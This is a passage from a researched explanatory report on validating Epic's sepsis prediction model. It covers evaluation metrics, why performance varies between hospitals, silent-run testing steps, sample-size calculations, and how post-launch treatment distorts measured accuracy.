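For the encounter-level result, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began. In the example, that score is above the threshold, so the stay counts as one true alert and the four early alerts are not counted. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, so twenty false alerts count the same as one.

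The prediction-level method evaluates each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the example, it did for the eight scores in hours 22 to 29. Only two of those were above the threshold, so the sensitivity is 25%. The four early alerts were false, so the PPV is two out of six, or 33%. The encounter-level method gives the same patient a perfect result.

The encounter-level method makes a model look better than it is, partly because it discards those early false alerts and partly because patients without sepsis tend to have shorter stays. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. The model has few chances to raise a false alert for a patient who leaves within a few hours. The method also requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance.

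| | AUROC per stay | AUROC per score | Sepsis within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 4 hours |
| Mass General Brigham, tuned | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| Tufts, untuned | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |

In the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours, or four to eight alerts to find one who developed it at any point during the stay. The whole-stay window suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list, and the four-hour window suits one that expects a nurse to go to the bedside at once.

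Tufts stands out, and its result got worse when the researchers simulated muting, in which hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, as they often do. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per score was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The AUROC of 0.53 probably describes one alert setting, not the model's ranking at all thresholds. An AUROC calculated from a single threshold is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The supplement by Tuttle and colleagues gives a sensitivity of 7% and a specificity of 99% with muting, at a threshold of 25, and their average is 53%. The 0.62 may also describe a single setting, which would help explain why Tufts looks so much worse than the others.

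Muting also lowers the result almost automatically, because muted patients stay in the count as unflagged. If the model correctly flags a patient in hour 2 and sepsis begins in hour 7, the patient counts as caught once and as missed in each hour between, although staff had already received the warning. Counting muted patients this way is fairer when the first alert comes too early. An alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false, staff dismiss it, and the mute then blocks a second alert during the hours when one might have been useful. Hospitals can test this on their own data by trying different muting periods before launch. Muting reduces the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues found that the PPV stayed low when alerts were silenced for eight hours.

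The encounter-level method does not overstate every model's performance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, 2026). The AUROC was roughly 0.67 whether they judged each stay by its highest score or judged every score. When they shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time that other patients had spent in intensive care before sepsis began, the AUROC per stay rose by 0.08, because the longer records had given patients without sepsis more chances of a high score by luck. Whether the method overstates or understates performance therefore depends on how long patients with and without the condition stay, which is specific to the site.

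The prediction-level method has problems too. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, note that old records come from patients treated by staff who saw no alerts. Once a live alert leads a nurse to act, everything that happens to the patient afterwards may change, so later scores in the old records no longer show what the model would do. They accept a count that stops at each patient's first alert as an accurate measure of workload, provided that staff ignore all later alerts. It seems sensible for a hospital to calculate both kinds of figure and ask any vendor which kind it is quoting.

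### A threshold of 25 at four sites

At Tufts, where the model was not tuned, Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 caught 62% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of two hours. For each of the four systems where the model was tuned, the score that caught 60% of cases shows how the same starting point would have worked there. The share of hospital stays flagged can be calculated from the sensitivity, specificity and sepsis rate that Wong and colleagues measured.

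| Site | Score that caught 60% of cases | Stays flagged at that score | PPV at that score | Effect of using 25 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | about 19% | 13% | Catches fewer than 60%, with fewer alerts |
| Oregon | 29 | about 15% | 26% | Catches more than 60%, with more alerts |
| Emory | 37 | about 8% | 25% | Catches more than 60%, with more alerts |
| MetroHealth | 35 | about 5% | 20% | Catches more than 60%, with more alerts |

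Emory and MetroHealth would have noticed the problem quickly, because staff complain about extra alerts. Michigan might not have noticed at all, because its problem was missed cases, which produce no alert. To find them, a hospital has to go through its records and work out who had sepsis.

The scores differ partly because each system had trained its own version of the model and partly because the systems' patients and routines differ. Even one hospital group may need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. A threshold of 18 would have flagged 36% of the admitted patients and caught 69% of the cases among them. Few hospitals could respond to that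 many alerts, so the choice of threshold also has to account for how many staff are available.

Epic fixed what a vendor can fix centrally, above all the definition of sepsis and the way the model combines its inputs. But localisation gives each hospital more to check, because tuning produces a new model that no other hospital has run. The published results from Emory or Oregon are therefore only a rough guide to how it will behave. Epic does not dispute the need for local testing. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026), its spokesperson said that localisation was designed to address differences between sites, and that advice to validate and customise models locally "is consistent with guidance Epic provides customers".

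### Whether patients do better

None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the model prevented deaths. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham, no clinician saw the model's scores, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on patients.

Old records can give an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes an alert prevents. For a model that scores each patient once, Schuler and colleagues show that this number is (1 − ρ) times the number of patients the model correctly flags, where ρ is the risk with the treatment that the alert prompts, divided by the risk without it. If the treatment always works, ρ is zero and the alert prevents every bad outcome it predicts. If the treatment does nothing, or doctors would have given it anyway, ρ is one and the alert prevents none. The records show how many patients a model would have flagged, but they contain no information about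 ρ.

In the four health systems, 755 of the 7,401 patients with sepsis died in hospital. If the model flagged 60% of those who died, the same share as among all patients with sepsis, its alerts could have prevented anywhere from zero to about 450 deaths. Many of the flagged patients were presumably already receiving antibiotics.

The Mass General Brigham researchers know of only one study that links Epic's sepsis model to better outcomes, and it was of version 1. Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital system introduced an alert and found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis afterward. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

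Schuler and colleagues prefer a randomised trial, in which a hospital shows the alerts for some patients and suppresses them for others, then compares the outcomes and counts the alerts staff had to handle. They concede that running a trial for every such model may be impractical.

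## Why does one model perform differently from hospital to hospital?

Hospitals differ in which patients they treat, how staff order and record tests, and how they decide afterwards who had sepsis. A model's results depend on all of these, so the same model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. Version 1 of Epic's model is the clearest example, because every customer ran it with the same weights.

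*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network that were running version 1, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained each hospital's results from the researchers.

| Hospital | C | I | G | H | F | D | E | A | B |
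|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

At hospital A, the largest of the nine, the model did barely better than guessing. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

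The link with the sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8, but without those two it is only about −0.2. Hospital H had a mid-range sepsis rate and a poor AUROC, so some other factor affected performance there. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer, which tend to occur together.

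### How common sepsis is

The sepsis rate affects how likely an alert is to be correct, even if the model works exactly as before. If the hospital with 1,000 admissions had 20 patients with sepsis instead of 70, and the alert kept its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90%, the share of alerts that were correct would fall from about 31% to 11%.

| | 70 sepsis cases | 20 sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
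| True alerts | 42 | 12 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 31% | 11% |

Staff still receive 110 alerts, down from 135, but about eight are now false for every true one. Something similar happened at Michigan, where the PPV of version 1 was 12% in the first study and 8% in the second. The sepsis rate also dropped from 6.6% to 4.9%, which alone would have cut the PPV to about 9%.

A vendor can foresee this effect and could print a table of PPVs for a range of sepsis rates, but the hospital has to supply its own rate. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, which they usually do not.

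### How ill the other patients are

The AUROC depends on the patients without sepsis as well as on those who have it. If most patients without sepsis have sprained ankles, the model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. If they have pneumonia or are recovering from major surgery, their heart rates and blood tests look much like those of patients with sepsis, so the model gives both groups similar scores.

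At the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of one tuned copy of version 2 was lower for patients who needed care more urgently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUROC of 0.95 for emergency patients whom triage nurses rated less urgent, although only 30 of them had sepsis. It was 0.88 for urgent patients, 0.86 for the next group up and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. A hospital that receives many ambulances and few minor injuries would therefore get a lower overall AUROC from the same model.

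Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build the models to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the original and new patients raised it to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike, rather than from flaws in the models.

Models do not always do worse at specialist hospitals. The same paper describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model tested ranked patients more accurately at the cancer centres.

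The same measurement can also mean something different in sicker patients. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, studied 11,864 sepsis episodes at a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca. They compared 61 measurements between episodes with and without sepsis in each of nine departments. In the emergency department 58 differed, but in intensive care only 23 did. White blood cell counts did not differ in the cancer department, plausibly because chemotherapy disturbs them. That might help explain why version 1 did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients.

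Part of the contrast between departments probably comes from their size, because a small department has too few cases to show a modest difference. But accuracy was also lower in critical care than in the emergency department. The AUROC of the team's own model fell from 0.975 to 0.857, and that of the public early warning score NEWS fell from 0.79 to 0.46.

A vendor can predict that accuracy will vary with severity and can publish separate results for each type of ward, but only the hospital knows what share of its patients falls into each group.

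### Where sepsis starts

Many patients arrive with sepsis or develop it within hours. Others catch an infection during their stay, often after surgery or weeks of treatment for something else. Wong and colleagues think version 2 is probably better at detecting sepsis that starts outside the hospital. It had its lowest AUROCs at Michigan and Oregon, where 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. It did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where the shares were 72% and 60%.

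The order is not perfect, since MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share. One comparison within Mass General Brigham reversed the pattern. Patients admitted directly to a ward typically developed sepsis 35 hours after arrival, compared with about three hours for those admitted through the emergency department, yet the model ranked the direct admissions slightly better (0.80 against 0.75). The place of onset probably matters partly because it correlates with how ill the surrounding patients are.

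The vendor could test the model separately on the two kinds of sepsis before selling it. A hospital could then count its own cases of each kind from its records and should know roughly how well the model will perform there. At the Tufts hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found that 72% of cases began within the first 12 hours.

### How staff order and record tests

A model's input comes from the patient record, which staff at different hospitals fill in differently. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ovarian tumour data that 40 clinicians collected at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from none to about 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians who recorded high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. A model trained on rough data may do worse on precise data, so more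 careful measurement does not necessarily help.

A model can also learn things about the hospital that have little to do with the disease. One group trained a model to detect hip fractures on 17,587 X-rays from several sites, and it had an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC was 0.67. When they also matched for factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from differences in which patients were sent to which scanner and how urgently.

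A sepsis model's performance also depends on the timing of tests. Epic could warn customers that version 2's first-hour scores are unreliable without a blood count, but it could not know how quickly each hospital's laboratory would return the results.

### Inputs that depend on what doctors already suspect

An order for a test or drug reflects a judgement, and its meaning depends on who places it and when. Suppose nurses at one hospital order a lactate test for every feverish patient on arrival, while at another only a doctor who suspects sepsis orders one. A model that treats the order as a warning sign will produce many false alerts at the first hospital. It will look accurate at the second, but will mostly flag patients the doctor already suspects have sepsis.

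Version 1 had this problem at Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues found that it ranked patients no better than chance before treatment began.

The vendor chooses the model's inputs, so it can foresee the risk and remove the worst inputs, but it cannot see how freely each hospital's staff order tests. Each buyer can measure the effect by repeating the Michigan test on its own records.

### Who counts as a case

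The sepsis rate in a hospital's records also depends on what its clinicians order. Sepsis-3 relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so two hospitals with identical patients will report different rates if one takes cultures more readily. The same score for the same patient may then count as a true alert at one hospital and a false alert at the other. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues used this definition, so the choice of definition cannot explain the gaps between them, but differences in ordering might.

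The definition of sepsis also affects how much a model's measured performance differs between hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC was 0.88 at academic centres and 0.90 at community hospitals under Sepsis-3, but 0.82 and 0.87 under the national surveillance definition.

Expert review does not remove the problem. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. The vendor can choose a sound definition and state it plainly, but only the hospital's own staff can determine whether its records capture the same thing, usually by reading a sample of charts.

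### Alert thresholds

A threshold tested in one group of patients can perform very differently in another. Patel and colleagues compared two studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index that both used a threshold of 45.

| | Patients with metastatic cancer | People aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the group | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 23% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |
| PPV | 38% | 22% |

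Most people with advanced cancer have fairly high scores, so the threshold flags more of those who die and also more of those who live. A vendor can predict that a threshold will perform differently at another hospital, but only that hospital can see the distribution of its patients' scores.

### Change over time

Performance can also change from year to year at the same hospital. For example, across 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the death rate predicted by the EuroSCORE model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overprediction.

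Change can also be sudden. Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient more than doubled. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. At Mass General Brigham, researchers saw no drift in version 2, but they tracked it for only five and a half months.

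A successful model can even make its own predictions look wrong. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks false in the records. Vendors can foresee that a model's performance will drift, but not when or in which direction. The hospital sees the drift first if it keeps comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

### What four health systems can tell a fifth

Hospital buyers often look at the average result of published studies, but they would learn more from a 95% prediction interval. This is the range that should contain a new site's result 95% of the time if that site resembles the earlier ones. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 for version 2, which are enough to calculate a rough interval.

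An AUROC cannot be higher than 1, but a simple interval around these four values would extend to 1.04. Analysts usually avoid this by converting each value p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and converting the result back at the end.

1. The four logits are 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44. Their mean is 1.97 and their standard deviation is 0.42.
2. The variation between sites and the uncertainty about the mean both count, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 + 1/4), which gives 0.47.
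3. With only four sites, the multiplier for 95% is 3.18 (from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom), instead of the familiar 1.96. The margin is 3.18 × 0.47, or about 1.50.
4. The interval on the logit scale is 0.47 to 3.48. Converted back, it is an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.97.

The model's ranking at a fifth health system could therefore be nearly perfect, or about as poor as version 1's at Michigan in 2021. The 95% confidence interval for the average across health systems is much narrower, at 0.79 to 0.93, but a single buyer's result could fall outside it.

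The calculation relies on assumptions that do not quite hold. It treats the four systems as a random sample, but all four had research teams that wanted to study the model. Emory's figure combines six hospitals, which probably hides some variation. All four systems had tuned the model on their own records, so the interval is little help in predicting performance at a hospital that does not. The method also assumes that logits follow a bell curve, which four values are too few to check.

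Much of the interval's width comes from having so few sites. Adding the 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and the 0.86 at Tufts narrows it to 0.74 to 0.95, although Tufts did not tune the model.

Even after a model has been tested on many groups of patients, its performance at a new hospital can be hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for its AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, so a new hospital might see from about a quarter to nearly twice the deaths the model predicted.

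### Whether to replace external validation

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever simply "validated". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so a good result applies only to the setting and period in which it was obtained. They also reject the usual thresholds for success, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, as having no scientific basis. They question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, because researchers may then report one favourable setting. They recommend more and better validation, at many sites and over time.

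Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that companies sell models to many kinds of hospitals, while researchers tend to choose external datasets because they are available. Good results on a few such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital that buys it. Youssef and colleagues also don't expect a model to work equally well everywhere if its inputs reflect how care is organised. If a model for predicting readmissions did as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto and Durham, they would want to know how that was possible. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model for each hospital as a move towards their own view.

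Under their proposal, a hospital would first test a model on its past records, then run it silently, then tune it on data from that run. The hospital would repeat the validation periodically for as long as it used the model. Software companies already manage other machine learning systems this way.

The proposal is persuasive as an alternative to a single external study, which is a weak basis for buying a model, but less persuasive as a replacement for studies of many sites. When Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63, a reader could reasonably have wondered whether Michigan was unusual. The results from the nine networked hospitals made that much less likely, since all nine were below 0.76, the bottom of the range Epic had advertised. A hospital that looks only at its own result cannot tell whether the model is faulty or fits its own patients poorly, so it cannot know whether to tune the model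 or stop using it.

A hospital also cannot detect some faults by testing a model only at its own site. A model that has learned to recognise a scanner may perform excellently in local tests as long as the hospital keeps that scanner and uses it for the same kinds of patients. Comparing the model's results across hospitals with different equipment would reveal the problem before the hospital replaces the scanner. Si and colleagues note more generally that external validation shows whether the links between inputs and outcomes hold across different patients, health systems and methods of measurement.

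Small hospitals also take a long time to collect enough cases for a validation study. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a study needs at least 100 to 200. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham, both rural-type "critical access" hospitals, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. One of them alone would need about a year to collect 100, and its patients or laboratory might have changed by then.

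The disagreement narrows once it is clear where the model will be used. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026), a review of models for lung problems around surgery, recommends matching the validation to the intended setting. Local tests and a silent run may be enough for a model that one hospital builds for itself, but validation across institutions becomes particularly important for a model meant to work elsewhere. By that standard, Epic's sepsis model needs both local and cross-institution validation, because Epic sells it to hundreds of hospitals.

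## How does a hospital test a model it has bought?

A hospital tests the model in a silent run, in which it runs the model on its own patients, hides the scores from the staff who treat them, and compares the scores with what happened to the patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how clinical AI fares after launch, notes that silent runs vary widely in method and have no formal guidance. Still, regulators' advice and published tests mostly describe the same work, which comes to about ten steps.

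1. State the decision that the alert should change. For sepsis it might be "a rapid response nurse examines the patient within half an hour". Who responds determines how many false alerts are tolerable, and the response itself determines how early the warning must come.

2. Map the model's inputs to local codes. The model may expect one lactate result, while the hospital stores lactate under several codes from several analysers. Someone who knows the laboratory system has to match each input and check that a plausible share of patients have a value. This matters because a model may treat an unmatched input as missing and produce a score anyway.

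3. Choose the outcome definition, including the moment when the illness counts as having begun, before anyone looks at the scores. The definition alone can raise or lower the AUROC, as it did at Mass General Brigham, so a team that chooses late can choose the flattering one. Clinicians should then read a sample of charts to check that the definition picks out the right patients.

4. Set the sample size, which depends mainly on the number of sepsis cases and much less on the total number of patients.

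5. Run the model silently and store every score with its time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. It scored 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the researchers checked the results month by month. Old records are a useful rehearsal, but only a live run shows whether inputs arrive in time. The MHRA also recommends stress testing, to check that the system can keep up with clinical timelines.

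6. Measure performance before staff have recognised the illness. The analyst drops every score recorded after the first order for cultures, antibiotics or lactate, and measures how far each correct alert came ahead of that order. In Oregon, version 2 of Epic's model gave a median warning of 10.3 hours before sepsis began, but Wong and colleagues found that it was only 3.4 hours ahead of the clinicians. At Emory it was 1.4 hours ahead of them.

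7. Set the threshold by the workload that staff can carry. If a hospital sees 100 patients a day and its nurses can check ten, the threshold can flag at most 10% of stays. The score that caught 60% of cases flagged about 5% of stays at MetroHealth and 19% at Michigan, so these nurses could have kept up at the first and not at the second. The count should include repeat alerts about the same patient.

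8. Check subgroups. At Stanford, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested Epic's End-of-Life Care Index on cancer inpatients. It flagged 28 of the 105 patients whose doctors would not have been surprised if they died within a year. Among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "other", it flagged 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. These are small numbers, and the yardstick was doctors' judgement instead of actual deaths, but a hospital would want to know before relying on the score.

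9. Decide. The choices are to launch, to launch on some wards only, to tune the model and test again, or to decline it. The fair comparison is with whatever the hospital uses now. At Stanford a governance group that includes executives takes the final decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*. WakeMed, in North Carolina, starts with small pilots among interested clinicians (Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*).

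10. Monitor the model, and agree before launch who can switch it off and on what evidence.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a hospital expects the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases and wants to measure that figure to within five percentage points either way. The standard formula for a proportion gives the number of cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity (0.60), d is the margin (0.05), and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The result is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 patients with sepsis. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, the hospital needs 369 / 0.03, or 12,300 encounters.

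| Margin around 60% | Sepsis cases | Encounters if 3% have sepsis | Encounters if 7% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 3,100 | 1,300 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 12,300 | 5,300 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 34,200 | 14,600 |

Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals together see 369 cases in about 11 days. Its two smallest would together need about 20 months, so they might do better to accept a wider margin or pool their results with similar hospitals.

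All 369 cases must be usable, so a hospital that had to leave out three in ten, as Michigan did, would need about 530 to start with. Estimates for subgroups would be less precise. A group that makes up a tenth of the 369 would contribute 37 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

The formula covers sensitivity only. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, set out a fuller method for external validation studies. It calculates four sample sizes and takes the largest:

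- one for the ratio of observed to predicted cases
- one for the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious
- one for the AUROC
- one for net benefit at the threshold that matters

The pmvalsampsize package for the statistics programs Stata and R calculates how large a sample the validation needs. The researcher has to supply the expected rate of the outcome, the expected AUROC and the likely spread of the model's predictions.

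One example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. Validating it takes at least 949 patients, the number needed to estimate the calibration slope. Estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases takes 423, and estimating the AUROC takes 347. About 408 of the 949 patients would deteriorate, well above the rule of thumb of 100 cases. In simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated model with 100 cases each, the observed risk at most levels of predicted risk varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from study to study.

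A hospital needs more patients to test a model when the outcome is rare. For a model of mechanical heart valve failure, expected in 1.8% of patients, *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) gives a sample size of 9,835 patients with 177 failures.

The calibration criteria apply only to models that output a probability, and the scores from version 2 only rank patients. The AUROC criterion still applies, but it is weak. With an expected AUROC of 0.85 and sepsis in 3% of encounters, the formula in the 2024 paper requires about 2,000 encounters and 60 cases for a confidence interval 0.1 wide. Sensitivity measured on those 60 cases would be uncertain by 12 percentage points either way. A hospital can therefore have a good estimate of the AUROC and still not know how many cases its threshold will miss.

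### What the vendor has to supply

The hospital needs a log of every score, a list of the model's inputs, and notice whenever the vendor changes the model.

The basic comparison needs only two tables, according to *Getting Started*, the instructions for Epic's testing software. One has a row for each score, with the patient, the time and the score. The other has a row for each event, such as the moment a patient met a sepsis definition. Matching the tables by patient shows which scores came before the event.

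Stanford's audit shows how a missing log can weaken a test. Epic's index scored patients daily, but the researchers could not retrieve past scores and had to use those from a single day. For the cancer inpatients that day was 14 June 2021, while the doctors gave their judgements between August 2021 and March 2022. Stanford had stored its own model's daily scores. That model flagged 89% of the patients the doctors were worried about, against 27% for Epic's index, but some of the gap may come from Epic's scores being two to nine months old. Stanford's model also flagged far more patients overall (75% against 21%), and the doctors could see its flags when they gave their answers. The comparison was therefore unfair to Epic in three ways, and a log of the index's daily scores would have fixed only the problem of old scores.

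The hospital needs the input list for the mapping in step 2. The list also shows whether the model uses orders that reveal what doctors already suspect. Some hospitals ask vendors for more information. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Valley Health System in New Jersey requires vendors to fill in a questionnaire on the model's design, bias and retraining.

If the vendor doesn't tell a hospital when the model changes, the hospital may unknowingly average the results of two different models. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's health, recommends version control, a way to return to the previous version, and a set procedure for telling users about changes.

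### Epic's testing software

In May 2024 Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source tool for testing predictive models that run inside the health record, whether Epic or another firm built them. The first version did not cover generative AI, and its first template was for models that produce a single output, such as a risk score. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) relayed Epic's claim that the software automates data collection and mapping, the most time-consuming part of validation. But the instructions suggest that it mainly automates the analysis that follows. The hospital has to set up its own process for gathering the two tables the tool uses, and the model's developer "should provide much of the detail" for the configuration.

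Epic's *User Guide* describes useful analyses, including a plot of sensitivity against the share of patients flagged, which step 7 requires. It also covers warning times, calibration, comparisons between groups and alerts about inputs that look incomplete. In May 2026, two years after the launch, the latest release was version 0.5.0, and Epic's *Changelog* warns that updates before version 1 may break existing set-ups.

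A hospital should check several of the defaults:

- When the software combines a patient's scores, it uses the highest one unless told otherwise. This is close to the encounter-level method that made version 2 look so much better at Tufts. Analysis of each score separately is also available.
- The number needed to treat, meaning how many patients staff must treat to prevent one bad outcome, relies on a fixed assumption about how well the treatment works.
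- The fairness audit marks a group if its result is more than 25% above or 20% below that of the largest group. If sensitivity is 60% in the largest group, the cut-off is 48%, and a group with 37 cases would fall below that by chance roughly one time in 15 even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

The guide also seems to read the calibration plot backwards. It describes points above the diagonal as a sign of overconfidence, but on a plot of observed rate against predicted risk, a point above the diagonal means that more patients fell ill than the model predicted.

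### What localisation adds

A hospital that retrains the model on its own records takes on part of the developer's job. It needs enough past records for training and a separate, later group of patients for the test. The sample sizes above cover only the test, and the hospital has to repeat the silent run after each retraining.

It would make sense for the hospital to run the vendor's original version silently alongside the tuned one to learn whether the tuning was worthwhile. Both can score the same patients, so this should take little extra work.

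### Why testing gets harder after launch

During a silent run, the alert cannot affect anyone's care. After launch it is supposed to affect care, and this changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it.

In the earlier example, 70 of 1,000 admissions had sepsis, and the model correctly flagged 42 of them. Suppose that after launch the nurses act on the alerts, and early treatment keeps 21 of those 42 patients from meeting the sepsis criteria. The records now show 49 cases, and the 21 prevented cases look like false alarms.

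| | Silent run | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis recorded | 42 | 21 |
| Flagged, no sepsis recorded | 93 | 114 |
| Not flagged, sepsis recorded | 28 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 31% | 16% |

The model has not changed, and the patients are better off. A team that looked only at these figures might retrain or abandon the model.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated clinicians who treated more and more of the patients flagged by a published model, with increasing success. At the extreme, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although its scores stayed the same.

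A live sepsis alert can also produce the opposite error, because it may help create the cases it appears to predict, as it could have done in Houston. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger at a given hospital.

A model can harm patients and still look accurate. If a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withhold treatment, more of those patients die and the prediction seems right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows mathematically that this can happen, and that a lower AUROC after launch is sometimes a good sign. It also shows that a model with good calibration before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions. Intuitively, if patients fall ill as often as before, the predictions have not helped them avoid illness.

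Ansari and colleagues discuss the possible remedies. The hospital could withhold the alert from a random group of patients and measure the model's performance on them, which avoids the distortion but becomes ethically awkward once staff rely on the alert. It could track patient outcomes instead, but these also change with the seasons and with other improvements in care, and they may fail to improve only because staff ignore the alert. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the distortion worse.

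Their own proposal is to estimate how much the alerts changed the rate of the outcome, and to correct for it:

true PPV = observed PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the alerts) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts lowered the sepsis rate by 21 per 1,000, and 135 per 1,000 patients had an alert. The correction adds 21/135, or about 16 points, to the observed 16%, which restores the original 31%. The 21 is hard to estimate because the hospital has to work out the effect of the treatment from its records, and an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would bias the result. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a sepsis alert that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

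If the alert affects care only when it fires, staff responses to alerts do not change the share of unflagged patients who turn out to have sepsis. In the example, that share is 28 of 865, or 3.2%, both before and after launch. A hospital can therefore track it without correcting for those responses, though it will also rise if sepsis becomes more common.

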